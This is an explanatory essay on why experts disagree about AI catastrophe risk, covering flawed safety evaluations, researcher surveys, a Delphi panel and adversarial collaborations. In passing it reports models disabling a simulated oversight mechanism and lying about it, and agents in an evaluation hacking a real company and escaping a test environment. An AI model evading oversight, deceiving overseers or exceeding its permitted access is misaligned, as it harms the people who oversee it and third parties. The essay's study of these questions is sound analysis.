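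The same gap can support opposite conclusions about danger. Concerned experts infer that a dangerous system could pass its tests, while sceptics can answer that some tests cause the behaviour they measure, so a harmless system could fail. In one laboratory study, researchers told models to achieve a goal "at all costs", and some models disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and then made false statements about this. It is unclear how often a model would do this for an ordinary user. Bengio and colleagues note that models have shown such behaviour only in rudimentary forms in particular laboratory settings, where they usually failed in basic ways or were easy to detect.

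Both complaints can be correct, and a calculation with invented numbers shows what follows. Let *s* be the chance that a test raises an alarm about a dangerous system and *f* the chance that it raises one about a harmless system. Bayes' rule then gives

odds of danger after an alarm = odds before × *s* / *f*

odds of danger after a clean result = odds before × (1 − *s*) / (1 − *f*)

The table applies this to a system that has a 20% chance of being dangerous before the test.

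| Test | Alarm if dangerous (*s*) | Alarm if harmless (*f*) | Chance of danger after an alarm | Chance of danger after a clean result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good test | 90% | 5% | 82% | 3% |
| Dangerous systems often recognise it | 30% | 5% | 60% | 16% |
| Artificial scenario often provokes bad behaviour | 90% | 50% | 31% | 5% |
| Both faults | 40% | 40% | 20% | 20% |

The concerned camp worries that a clean result offers little reassurance when systems recognise the test. Sceptics argue that an alarming result is much weaker evidence when the scenario provokes the bad behaviour. The test in the last row has both faults, so it has no value and everybody keeps their original estimate of catastrophe. Agreeing that evaluations are poor therefore does not bring the two camps' estimates closer together, because it means discounting some of the evidence that might have done so.

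Real events can be harder to explain away than laboratory results. The attack on Hugging Face began in an evaluation but hit a real company. OpenAI had set its agents a hacking task, so a sceptic has reason not to expect the same behaviour from an office assistant. But the task doesn't excuse the evaluation, which was meant to test hacking ability without hurting anyone.

### What follows from shared ignorance

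A common argument for slowing down AI is that nobody understands these systems. This reason is enough only if releasing a dangerous system would do more harm, or more lasting harm, than delaying a safe one, because a system that nobody understands could be safer than its tests suggest as well as more dangerous. Many concerned experts believe that release would be the worse mistake because they think a catastrophe could be permanent. A sceptic who sees little chance of permanent harm, and expects large benefits for medicine or science, can agree that nobody understands these systems and still oppose a delay.

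Another way to complete the argument is to put the burden of proof on developers, as regulators do with makers of new drugs. Poor understanding of a system then becomes a reason not to release it, because a developer who cannot predict its behaviour cannot show that it is safe. But no leading AI system could meet a strict version of this standard, including those that hundreds of millions of people already use. Regulators would have to decide how much proof to demand and for which uses, and people who agree about the state of the science could still disagree about that because they weigh the benefits and harms differently.

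Experts also know too little about the remedies. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which policymakers who act early may entrench measures that do not work, while those who wait for conclusive evidence may leave society exposed. Some governments' rules illustrate the first danger. They require extra safety measures for models trained with more than a set amount of computing power. Developers then found ways to improve models by giving them more computing power when they answer questions, so a model below the threshold may now be more capable than the rule assumed. Such a rule might still be better than none, but it will need revision.

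In 2025, several developers faced this kind of uncertainty when their tests could not rule out that new models would help novices develop biological weapons. They released the models with additional safeguards, which was cautious but easier for them than withholding the models. Someone more worried would say that a company that cannot rule out such help should not release the model at all. Both sides accept that the tests were inconclusive, but they differ over how far to trust the safeguards and how much delay is acceptable.

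Shared ignorance supports research on evaluation more directly. Suppose a regulator will block any system with more than a 10% chance of being dangerous. With the worthless test in the table, she blocks the system whatever the result. With the good test, she allows it after a clean result and blocks it after an alarm, so she avoids some needless delays and still catches most of the dangers. Better tests could also raise a sceptic's estimate of the danger. Someone who starts at 0.1% would reach only 1.8% after one alarm from the good test, but about 24% after alarms from two such tests with unrelated errors. Both camps therefore have a reason to fund better tests, as long as the results arrive in time to affect a decision.

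But wanting more research does not settle what companies should do in the meantime. Sarma and colleagues recommend preparing for several possible futures without first agreeing on how likely each one is, as defence planners do for a conflict over Taiwan. They suggest that governments reconsider their plans at set points, such as when AI systems can complete software projects lasting several weeks on their own. This is sensible, but it requires someone to be able to tell when a system has reached that point, and METR's tasks could no longer reliably measure the best models of early 2026.

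Both teams in Asterisk say that people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned and not give it enough power to cause a catastrophe if it is. A company can follow that advice without knowing whether its latest test result is an artefact, but it still has to judge how much power is too much.

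## Wider agreement on misuse and present harms than on misalignment

AI researchers agree more widely that people will do harm with AI than that a misaligned system will. In AI Impacts' December 2024 survey, 83% of respondents thought the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, compared with 46% for a powerful AI with badly set goals, Portfolio reports. A University College London (UCL) survey that asked a different question found much the same order. But when a panel of AI risk specialists estimated the probability of catastrophe, the panel put misalignment close behind weapons and cyberattacks and ahead of false information.

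### How much concern each scenario deserves

AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* presents the survey from December 2024. Respondents judged how much concern various scenarios deserve over the next 30 years. Portfolio gives these results:

| Scenario | Substantial or extreme concern |
|---|---|
| AI makes it easier to spread false information, such as deepfakes | 83% |
| AI manipulates public opinion on a large scale | 77% |
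| Dangerous groups gain powerful tools, such as engineered viruses | 69–72% |
| Authoritarian regimes use AI to control their populations | 69–72% |
| AI increases inequality | 69–72% |
| A powerful AI has badly set goals | 46% |
| AI causes a catastrophe | 43% |

The answers had barely changed in a year. *Researchers Weigh in on AI Concerns*, from America's New Majority Project, lists the 2023 figures as 86% for false information, 79% for manipulation and 73% for authoritarian control.

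The engineered viruses are the most useful comparison with misaligned AI, because both scenarios could kill a great many people and neither had done so by 2024. They differ mainly in whether a person or a machine intends the harm. False information is 37 points above badly set goals, and the viruses are at least 23 points above them. The timing and severity of the harms therefore don't fully explain the gap. Many respondents took a future mass killing less seriously when an AI system planned it than when people did.

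Still, nearly half of the respondents thought misaligned AI deserved substantial concern. They rated each scenario separately, so they could worry about all of them. Support for safety research was broader than concern about misalignment, with 72% wanting more or much more of it. TIME overstated the agreement in *Katja Grace* when it wrote that AI researchers all agree on the need to prioritise such research. In the 2023 survey that the article describes, 22% wanted the amount to stay the same.

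### The one thing that worries researchers most

In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) report the UCL survey. In June and July 2024 they emailed 99,516 people who had recently written AI papers, and analysed 4,260 responses. They asked one open question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?", and sorted the 3,718 answers into 51 categories, assigning each answer to up to three.

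| Main worry | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Malicious use | 10.6% |
| Misuse, meaning incorrect or inappropriate use | 9.9% |
| Misinformation | 8.8% |
| Impact on jobs | 7.1% |
| Alignment and control | 4.0% |
| Existential risk | 3.4% |

O'Donovan and colleagues emphasise the last figure and conclude that researchers tend to see AI as a normal technology, not a potential superintelligence. But answers about advanced AI were split across several categories. Alignment, existential risk, "advanced AI" (2.0%) and "disempowerment" (1.0%) together make up at most 10.4% of answers, about the same share as malicious use alone. Answers about how people use AI were also split, with nearly 25% of all answers mentioning malicious use, misuse, overuse or uncritical use. Answers about human use were therefore more than twice as common as those about advanced AI, a smaller gap than the 3% suggests.

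The two survey teams have criticised each other's methods. O'Donovan and colleagues argue that AI Impacts' request for a probability of extinction hides the uncertainty and diversity of researchers' views and excludes other ways of framing the risk. This is a reasonable complaint about that one question, but it overlooks the survey's questions about specific scenarios. AI Impacts also says that half of its respondents in 2023 answered questions about everyday risks such as misinformation before the survey had mentioned extinction. AI Impacts objects that the UCL survey had a response rate of 4%, against 15% for its own in 2023. O'Donovan and colleagues put their rate at 7.6%, but this counts everyone who started the survey, and the responses they analysed came from 4.3% of the people they emailed. Both surveys found much more concern about misinformation than about misalignment, which is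 reassuring because neither team had any wish to confirm the other's results.

### Why 3% does not contradict a 10% median

The median respondent to the AI Impacts survey gave a 10% chance of extinction or similar disempowerment, while about 3% of the UCL respondents named existential risk as their main worry. These results are compatible because one concerns how likely an outcome is and the other what worries respondents most. A researcher may see a 10% chance of disaster at some unknown date and still worry most about deepfakes in this year's election.

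The general version of AI Impacts' question also has no deadline, so a respondent could answer 10% while expecting the danger to come far in the future. Within AI Impacts' own survey, the two kinds of answer are consistent. About half of the respondents gave at least 10%, and nearly half thought misaligned AI deserved substantial concern within 30 years.

Still, a 10% chance of killing all 8.3 billion people amounts to 830 million expected deaths, far more than anyone expects from misinformation. Researchers who meant literal extinction and ranked their worries by expected deaths would put extinction first, but most researchers evidently do not. They may have been thinking mainly of disempowerment, or of a distant future, or they may have written down a number without working out what it implied. The computer scientist Thomas Dietterich suspects the last, and told Scientific American that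 most people who answer such surveys are probably not doing a careful risk analysis. In the UCL survey, 87% of respondents also thought that AI's benefits outweigh or balance its risks. The 3% is a reason to doubt that the 10% median reflects a conviction that guides researchers' priorities, though it does not refute the median.

### How risk specialists compare misuse and misalignment

The Delphi study by Saeri and colleagues allows a more direct comparison, because its 272 experts judged misuse and misalignment on the same scale. The study covered 24 risks from a taxonomy that condenses 1,725 risks listed in 74 earlier frameworks. To qualify, experts needed at least two years in a relevant job or three substantive contributions to research on AI governance and risk. They rated severity only for risks they knew about, so each risk had between 34 and 163 raters.

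Each expert spread 100 percentage points across five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, that each risk could cause in the five years to late 2030. They did this for two scenarios. Under "business as usual", governments and organisations add no new measures against AI risks. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they make cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks.

The first five rows of this table are the risks with the highest average severity under business as usual.

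| Risk | Chance of catastrophe by 2030, business as usual | With pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics (an AI race) | 16.6% | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Power centralization | 18.0% | 11% |
| False information | 12.8% | 5–10% |
| AI misalignment | about 17% | 9% |

Misalignment ranked outside the top five even though it had a higher chance of causing catastrophe than false information did. The ranking uses the average over all five levels of harm, so a risk that will very probably do moderate damage can outrank one that is more likely to be catastrophic.

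The panel's estimates for weapons and misalignment differ by only about four points under business as usual and three with mitigations. The 95% interval for weapons and cyberattacks runs from 15.1% to 27.5%, which includes the 17% estimate for misalignment. The misalignment estimate may also be too high, since specialists in misalignment may be unusually worried about it. When all the experts chose the three risks that concerned them most, weapons and cyberattacks came first with 26.8%, and misalignment was not in the top five. The experts therefore agreed more widely in worrying about misuse, although those who judged misalignment thought a catastrophe from it nearly as likely.

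The 21.5% for "dangerous capabilities" includes the risks of both terrorism and AI takeover, so it cannot settle the matter for either side. Saeri and colleagues define the category as abilities such as deception, cyber-offence and weapons design that may cause mass harm through malicious people, misaligned systems or malfunction. "Weapons and cyberattacks" covers only deliberate use of AI by people. An AI system that helps a terrorist make a virus could belong in both categories, while one that escapes its developer's control and attacks a power grid would fit under dangerous capabilities or misalignment.

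Nor can anyone combine the rows into a total. The panel gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe under business as usual. If these were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be at least

1 − 0.9^18 ≈ 85%

Saeri and colleagues warn against this reading because catastrophes are likely to be correlated, and they did not ask for a combined estimate.

All of these probabilities also depend on the study's low threshold for a catastrophe, which is a loss of more than $100 billion, or about $12 for each person alive. Saeri and colleagues first set the financial threshold at $10 billion but raised it because some of the risks already cause more damage than that every year. Such a harm would have to grow at most tenfold to count as a catastrophe, and no dramatic event would be needed. This helps explain why environmental harm and unemployment appear alongside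 weapons among the five risks that stayed above 10% even with mitigations. Forecasting tournaments that set the threshold at 800 million deaths produced estimates of 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030.

News reports can easily blur the difference between extinction and catastrophe. NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* quotes Hinton's 10% chance that AI kills everyone and, two sentences later, the Delphi panel's 10% chance of catastrophe. NDTV gives the panel's threshold for catastrophe, but a reader who remembers only the matching percentages will think more than 270 experts agree with Hinton about extinction.

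### Possible reasons for the gap

Researchers may worry most about harms they have already seen. Deepfakes and online fraud were common by 2024, while no misaligned AI had caused a disaster. The Delphi study gives this explanation some support, since its experts disagreed more about misalignment than about risks with a track record, such as cybercrime. But experience cannot be the whole explanation, because about 70% of AI Impacts' respondents thought that dangerous groups with tools such as engineered viruses deserved substantial concern, even though nobody had used AI to cause an epidemic.

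Respondents' concern seems to depend more on whether a harm's cause is familiar than on whether the event is. People already know that terrorists exist and that dictators spy on their subjects, so they can easily imagine either using a better tool. They have no such precedent for a machine that pursues its own ends. Inequality is also familiar, and about as many respondents worried about it as about the viruses, even though, like misalignment, it isn't a case of misuse.

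Misalignment also asks people to accept more assumptions. Suppose that a worry depends on *k* assumptions, that a share *a* of researchers accepts each one, and that accepting one makes a person no more likely to accept another. The share who accept them all is

share = *a*^*k*

With *a* = 83%, the share is 83% for one assumption, 69% for two and 47% for four. These figures are close to the survey results for false information, engineered viruses and badly set goals. The match proves nothing, because nobody has counted the assumptions and people who accept one are more likely to accept the rest. But the calculation shows that a large gap can arise even when no single assumption is very controversial.

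Sceptics object to these assumptions in particular. Scripps News compares predictions of extinction with Elon Musk's promise to put people on Mars, which at least raises the obvious question of whether the rocket and lander exist. Xing's point that a deadly virus is hard to manufacture and spread applies equally to a terrorist with an AI assistant, so it doesn't explain why experts agree more about misuse than about misalignment. The extra assumptions must be about the machine, such as that it would try to make and spread a virus and could evade the people monitoring it.

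Even among researchers in the UCL survey who think AGI is inevitable, only about 5% named existential risk or alignment as their main worry, compared with 1% of those who do not. The difference fits the idea that fear of misalignment depends on prior beliefs about what AI will become. This evidence is limited, because 10% of the doubters named hype, compared with 2% of the believers, and respondents who named hype usually could not name a second worry.

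Professional habits probably also contribute. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026) says that academic researchers grew wary of speculation after the "AI winters", periods when the field was known for overpromising. They learned to prefer rigorous results to predictions and to avoid discussing topics like a future superintelligence. Academics also dominate the surveys, and 77% of the UCL respondents worked in universities or research organisations.

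*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) is based on interviews with 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025. Twenty of them counted the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent risks, and the academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than those at the leading companies. Even so, the researchers most often raised concerns about the concentration of power and rapid progress behind closed doors, which are largely worries about what people will do. Working for a company does not by itself seem to make researchers fear misalignment. The differences O'Donovan and colleagues report between firms and universities concern hype, jobs and the environment.

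### After the incidents of 2026

These studies all predate July 2026, when OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face to find out how a test scored them. The attack weakens the argument that misalignment is purely hypothetical, since the agents did serious harm while pursuing an aim OpenAI had not intended. It removes one assumption from the list, that an AI agent would break into a real company without orders. The more demanding assumptions remain, because disempowering humanity would take far more than hacking a company.

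An October 2026 Cybernews poll of 103 researchers suggests that concern about misalignment has not overtaken concern about misuse. If a lack of real cases had been the main reason for the gap, concern about misalignment should have caught up after the summer. About 64% of respondents found it very or somewhat plausible that self-improving AI could pose a major risk to humanity within five years, but most still saw the major risks in how people use AI and how its spread affects society, according to Playtech. The poll had few respondents and no earlier poll used the same questions, so it is impossible to say whether the gap has narrowed. Evidence of misuse has grown too. NDTV reports that Anthropic and Google have disclosed attempts to use their models to develop biological weapons.

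Misuse and misalignment may also become harder to tell apart. The Los Angeles Times reports that AI agents began contacting suppliers and negotiating contracts this year, and Krueger told the newspaper that people increasingly delegate even decisions about whom to kill in a war. If a commander lets an AI system pick targets and it picks a school, investigators could blame the commander's recklessness or the system's failure to do what he wanted. As people delegate more, misalignment could cause everyday accidents and so become a more familiar worry, whatever happens to the risk of extinction.

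### Whether widely shared worries are the important ones

People who fear misalignment can object that these surveys measure how visible a danger is rather than how much it matters, and there is some evidence for this. O'Donovan and colleagues found that the researchers they surveyed and the British public most often chose the same three negative effects: disinformation, the use of data without consent, and cybercrime. If the researchers' choices reflected technical knowledge, one might expect them to differ more from the public's, though the comparison is rough because the researchers came from 92 countries. In the Delphi panel, overreliance on AI and its unsafe use ranked 8th among the experts' top concerns but 20th in severity. Saeri and colleagues suggest that experts may pick whatever is most salient outside their own field, but add that the severity scale may have missed part of what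 worried them.

O'Donovan and colleagues draw the opposite lesson. They want policymakers and researchers to work on harms that already clearly concern the public instead of speculating about future ones. There is a good argument for this, because when a harm is already happening, people can count the victims, try a remedy and see whether it works. Wide agreement also covers grave misuse risks, not just minor or visible problems. Most researchers worry about engineered viruses, and weapons and cyberattacks were the Delphi panel's most common concern and among the catastrophes it considered most likely.

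But a survey showing that people worry less about one harm doesn't justify neglecting it. A harm that kills 1,000 people every year and one that has a 0.1% chance each year of killing a million have the same expected number of deaths. Yet a researcher who works for 50 years has about a 95% chance of never seeing the second harm occur, and would probably name the first in any survey. The difficulty for the concerned camp is that this example assumes the 0.1%. For misalignment, that number has to come from expert judgment, while anyone can count the deaths from the first harm.

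## What opponents found when they worked together

In the two fullest attempts to bring the sides together, opponents learned to state each other's arguments and agreed on much of what the next few years would bring, but they hardly changed their minds about the probability of catastrophe. The Forecasting Research Institute ran the first attempt in the spring of 2023. The second is the joint essay that the *AI 2027* and *AI as Normal Technology* teams published in Asterisk in November 2025. Events in 2026 already provide a first test of some shared forecasts, and not all of them look likely to hold.

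### Eleven sceptics and eleven concerned experts

The 2023 study was an adversarial collaboration, a joint project in which people who disagree try to find the source of their disagreement. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes its two groups of 11. The sceptics had taken part in the institute's 2022 forecasting tournament, put the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 below 1%, and explained their forecasts well. Nine were superforecasters and two were specialists. The concerned group consisted of AI safety researchers and well-informed generalists whom the institute expected to put that chance above 10%. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the study, recommended or approved the specialists in the concerned group.

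The two groups forecast the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100. Rosenberg and colleagues defined this as extinction, or a collapse in which, for at least a million years, fewer than a million people are alive or annual world output is below $1 trillion. This definition is much narrower than the one AI Impacts uses. It excludes a case that AI Impacts' respondents could count as a catastrophe, in which machines take all power from a large and healthy human population.

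The project lasted eight weeks. The sceptics first read a series of essays that argue for taking AI risk seriously, and most of them attended question sessions with experts from Google DeepMind and elsewhere. Everyone debated on a private forum. Every two weeks each participant also had a video call with a member of the other group, where each had to summarise the other's view. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31.

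The sceptics' median estimate of the chance of existential catastrophe rose from 0.10% at the start to 0.12% at the end, while the concerned participants' median fell from 25% to 20%. The sceptics' rise is doubtful, since their mean fell from 0.54% to 0.46%. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised them. Three of the six said this was because governments and the public were taking AI risk more seriously after the release of GPT-4, so they might have lowered their estimates without talking to the sceptics.

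Misunderstanding does not explain much of the gap. In a survey at the end, each group listed the other's best arguments, and the lists were close to what the other group had written about itself. Both groups knew that sceptics think extinction would require many things to go wrong and that killing everyone is hard, and that the concerned group thinks alignment is difficult and that competition makes developers careless. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary noticed that the sceptics had not mentioned the first argument on the concerned group's own list, that survival would require many things to go *right*. The two sides do place the burden of proof differently, though Rosenberg and colleagues quote only one concerned participant making this argument.

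The two groups also remained far apart when asked about mass death rather than the end of humanity. The median sceptic gave a 1% chance that AI would kill more than 60% of people within a five-year period before 2100, while the median concerned participant gave 32%. So the dispute is not mainly about whether a few survivors could hide in remote places.

Opponents who work together often keep their original views, but not always. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports the same result from the institute's earlier tournament, after four months of discussion. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of the scholars who had worked with their opponents said that someone's beliefs had shifted, 24% said that nobody's had, and 41% said it was complicated. Those scholars could usually test their theories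 with an experiment, but nobody can do that for forecasts of extinction by 2100.

### How to score a crux

Arguments had not changed people's minds in 2022, so Rosenberg and colleagues looked for evidence that might. They asked participants to propose cruxes, meaning questions whose answers would change someone's view of the main dispute. Nearly all the cruxes had to have answers by 2030, so that people would not have to wait until 2100 to learn something.

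A good crux must be able to change a person's forecast a lot, and the change must be reasonably likely. Suppose Alice gives a 20% chance of existential catastrophe. She thinks there is a 35% chance that by 2030 AI systems will copy themselves and avoid shutdown. If they do, her estimate will rise to 28%. Her estimate if they do not is then already fixed, because her two possible future estimates, weighted by their probabilities, must average out to her present one:

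0.35 × 28% + 0.65 × 15.7% ≈ 20%

If she expected to end up higher on average, she should raise her estimate today. Her expected change is therefore zero, but the expected *size* of the change is not:

0.35 × 8 + 0.65 × 4.3 ≈ 5.6 percentage points

This simple measure treats a move from 0.1% to 0.2% as trivial, although it doubles the risk. Rosenberg and colleagues therefore used a logarithmic score, which amounts to the uncertainty that the answer would remove on average. If *P* is the present estimate, *c* the chance that the event happens, and *P*₁ and *P*₀ the estimates after it does or does not, then

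score = H(*P*) − [*c* × H(*P*₁) + (1 − *c*) × H(*P*₀)]

where H(*p*) = −*p* log₁₀ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₁₀(1 − *p*). H is zero for someone who is certain and largest for someone at 50%. Alice starts with an uncertainty of 0.217 and expects to have about 0.213 left, so her crux scores 0.0045. A crystal ball that revealed whether the catastrophe will happen would remove the whole 0.217. Her crux is worth about 2% of that, which would have put it among the best that the concerned group found.

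The arithmetic also limits how far sceptics can expect to move. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% cannot consistently give more than a 10% chance of ever reaching 1%, because a larger chance would by itself raise the average of their possible future estimates above 0.1%. Expecting to move little follows from being confident, whether or not the confidence is justified, so it doesn't prove that a sceptic has a closed mind.

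### The best cruxes

Participants and researchers produced about 250 ideas. Rosenberg and colleagues turned the most promising into 33 questions for ten-minute forecasts and four that people studied for about an hour. The table gives median answers to some of the most revealing questions. Before any of these events, the concerned group's median forecast was 25% and the sceptics' was 0.1%.

| Event by 2030 | Concerned: chance of event | Concerned: risk if it happens | Sceptics: chance of event | Sceptics: risk if it happens |
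|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR or a similar group finds that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown | 25% | 25% | 1% | 1% |
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their estimates of catastrophe | 20% | 6% | 3% | 0.1% |
| Experts accept a theoretical solution to alignment | 5% | 2% | 5% | 0.1% |
| The median superforecaster gives at least a 5% chance of extinction by AI | 30% | 28% | 5% | 1% |
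| Two great powers declare war and fight for at least a year | 11.5% | 40% | 2% | 0.2% |

The first question did most to bring opponents together. One representative pair, to whom Rosenberg and colleagues gave the aliases Blake and Yael, shows how. Blake, a sceptic, gave a 0.2% chance of catastrophe and Yael gave 22.9%, a gap of 22.7 points. If METR found the dangerous abilities, Blake would rise only to 0.22% while Yael would rise to 30.5%, so they would disagree more. If METR did not find them by the end of 2030, Yael would fall to 19.4% and Blake would hardly move. Combining their views gives the discovery a 22% chance, so the gap they should expect is

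0.22 × 30.3 + 0.78 × 19.2 ≈ 21.6 points

The best crux would close about one point of the gap, a reduction of about 5% on the study's logarithmic scale. Most of that reduction comes from the case where nothing alarming happens and the concerned side becomes slightly less worried.

The events that would sway each group are mostly different. The concerned group wanted to know about progress in alignment. Sceptics cared more about new weapons that could kill everyone and about real cases of AI seeking power. An accepted solution to alignment would reduce the concerned group's median estimate from 25% to 2% but would not change the sceptics' median. Research that fully answered one side's questions could therefore fail to convince the other.

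For both groups, the most informative question resolving by 2030 was whether people like themselves would change their minds. This can be sensible, since a trusted colleague's change of mind suggests that there is new evidence. But it also means that members of each group could wait for one another to change their minds first. The concerned group would give some weight to a change of mind among superforecasters, but most sceptics said they would not change their views at all if the alignment researchers became less worried.

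Several popular topics were nearly worthless as cruxes. The median participant in each group would learn nothing about the risk of catastrophe from US growth averaging at least 4% a year between 2023 and 2030, scientific articles and popular apps written by AI, or a law requiring tests of AI before release. Participants also disagreed about what faster growth would mean. Ten said that growth in the world economy of more than 15% in a single year by 2070 would raise their estimate of the risk, eight said it would lower it, and four said it would make no difference. Some thought such growth would prove that people could control powerful AI, while others thought it would prove only that powerful AI had arrived.

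Rosenberg and colleagues did not ask how people would react if several of the events happened together, which could well happen, and they may have missed better questions. But the Forecasting Research Institute points out that a single question is unlikely to remove most of a large disagreement, because people who expected it to would already disagree less.

Most of the cruxes remain open in October 2026. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face broke out of a test environment, which is the sort of demonstration sceptics had asked for. But the METR question also requires that systems can acquire resources and escape deactivation in the wild. Superforecasters had not moved toward 5% when METR asked some of them in 2025; their median was 0.15%.

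### Closer views over a thousand years

One participant suggested asking about a longer period and a wider range of harms. The new survey covered human extinction caused by AI, a fall in population of at least half, and a collapse in well-being to below 4 on a ten-point scale. The two groups' medians came much closer:

| Period in which AI causes at least one of these harms | Concerned | Sceptics |
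|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| At any time in the next 1,000 years | 40% | 30% |

80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) lists among the study's most striking conclusions that even some sceptics see a real chance of catastrophe within a thousand years. On this evidence, many sceptics expect the danger later. Both groups thought that AI better than people at more than 95% of economically relevant kinds of mental work would probably exist by 2100. The median sceptic put the probability at 90%, and the median concerned participant put it at 88%. But the groups disagreed about when AI would replace humanity as the main force shaping the future, with a median date of 2045 among the concerned and 2450 among the sceptics. The sceptics thought that some important tasks would still need people,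 that robots would take longer than software, and that people might choose not to deploy powerful systems.

The 30% and the 40% are less alike than they look, though, because both combine extinction with outcomes that humanity could recover from. On the chance that an AI system deliberately wipes out humanity by 2100, the two groups' medians were 12% and 0.02%, a factor of 600 apart. And nobody has a record of accuracy over centuries, so two similar guesses about the year 3000 could both be worthless. The agreement shows that few of these sceptics consider AI harmless. One of them wrote, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk." But a policymaker can't use it to decide how urgently to act, because the two groups disagree about timing.

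Rosenberg and colleagues trace part of the remaining dispute to differences in general outlook. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from the extinction of large mammals on most continents after humans arrived, and expected a more intelligent newcomer to be bad for its predecessors. The concerned group also trusted long theoretical arguments more. Commenters on the institute's summary disagreed about why. One suspected special pleading unless the concerned participants also trust such arguments on other subjects. Another replied that anyone who predicts a break with history has to rely on theory, since the historical record counts against the prediction. That reply explains why the concerned group argues as it does, but long arguments about the future often fail, so a reader can reasonably give them less weight.

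### The essay the rival teams wrote together

The second attempt began with a search for disagreement. In July 2025 the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre at Georgetown University, held a two-day workshop. Thomas Larsen of the *AI 2027* team, Sayash Kapoor and the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini tried to find strongly held disagreements about the near term. They were surprised to fail. Carlini then wrote a first draft of an essay on what the teams had in common, and Larsen, Eli Lifland, Daniel Kokotajlo, Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan revised it with him until it represented their views. Asterisk lists eleven points, most of which come with a reservation:

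| Shared claim | Reservation |
|---|---|
| 1. Before strong AGI, AI will be a normal technology | The *AI 2027* team thinks it may stop being normal somewhat before strong AGI |
| 2. Strong AGI in the near future would not be normal | Narayanan and Kapoor think no laboratory can build it without slow feedback from the real world |
| 3. Most existing benchmarks will probably saturate soon | Narayanan and Kapoor do not think this makes the underlying jobs easy to automate |
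| 4. AI may still fail at everyday tasks, and strong AGI may not arrive this decade | The *AI 2027* team agrees "only barely" about strong AGI |
| 5. AI will matter at least as much as the internet | The *AI 2027* team expects something far more important soon afterwards |
| 6. Alignment is unsolved | The *AI 2027* team expects other safeguards to fail against superhuman systems |
| 7. AI must not control critical systems | The *AI 2027* team might allow it later, after rigorous proof of safety |
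| 8. Transparency and audits help | None stated |
| 9. Governments need the expertise to follow AI | None stated |
| 10. The spread of AI through the economy is generally good | Neither team wants to spread it everywhere as fast as possible |
| 11. A secret intelligence explosion would be dangerous | Narayanan and Kapoor expect outside bottlenecks to prevent an explosion |

The first two points are compatible because both depend on whether "strong AGI" has arrived. Both teams expect AI to be ordinary technology until then, and both expect upheaval if strong AGI arrives within the next decade, so everything they dispute is now about whether and when it will arrive. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that its arrival within a decade would mean their view had failed or stopped being useful. This commitment is welcome because it names an event that would count against them, although the warning would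 be of little use by the time that event happened.

The two teams' agreement on the fourth point, that strong AGI would probably not arrive before 2029, was also narrow and depended partly on when they wrote it down. In November 2025, the *AI 2027* team's median dates for strong AGI were 2030 for Kokotajlo, 2033 for Larsen and 2035 for Lifland. When they published *AI 2027* seven months earlier, Kokotajlo's median was 2028, so he could not have agreed to the statement then.

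### The shared forecasts in October 2026

The forecast about benchmarks is on track. Both teams thought it possible that by 2027 or 2028 AI would match or beat the best human experts on all the tests of ability that leading companies were then reporting. They thought this possible even for ARC-AGI-3, which puts a system into unfamiliar games without instructions. According to the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, people can solve all of the games. The foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reported that the best leading model scored 0.5% when the test came out in March 2026. In September, the foundation reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) that the model scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard software, and 99.9% with software that uses OpenAI's own features for managing the model's memory. The lower score is the fair comparison with other companies' models.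 It is well short of saturation, but it is 62 points above the best score six months earlier.

Saturation is harder to define for other tests. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 programming problems. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026) and The Decoder report that OpenAI audited 138 problems its models often failed and found that at least 59.4% had faulty checks, which reject some correct solutions. That is at least 82 problems, or 16% of the test, so a programmer who solved everything correctly could lose up to 16 points on them. Saturation is also hard to define for Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions from many academic fields. The two teams set the bar at the performance of the best human expert in each question's field, marked by the test's own rules. Without scores for those experts, a model's overall percentage is not enough to tell whether it has passed that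 bar, so this part of the forecast cannot yet be judged.

Both teams expected that in early 2029 AI would still be unable to discover new science independently, but that forecast is now in doubt. In October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* (2026), many with proofs that a computer can check. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* reports that one result concerns the Riemann zeta function, which mathematicians have studied for well over a century, and that OpenAI warns of possible errors in the papers without such proofs. If even a few of the important results are correct, the forecast can be right only if mathematics doesn't count as science or the model did not work independently.

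The forecast looks safer outside mathematics. Anthropic said in September that Claude had helped discover a new enzyme system. But *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), in The New York Times, reports that a group in Copenhagen had studied the system for four years and shared its findings with Claude. Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents two unpublished research questions. The agents did all the engineering, but the scientists who had worked on the questions rejected both results. Two cases are very few, and the agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8, which is no longer among the strongest models.

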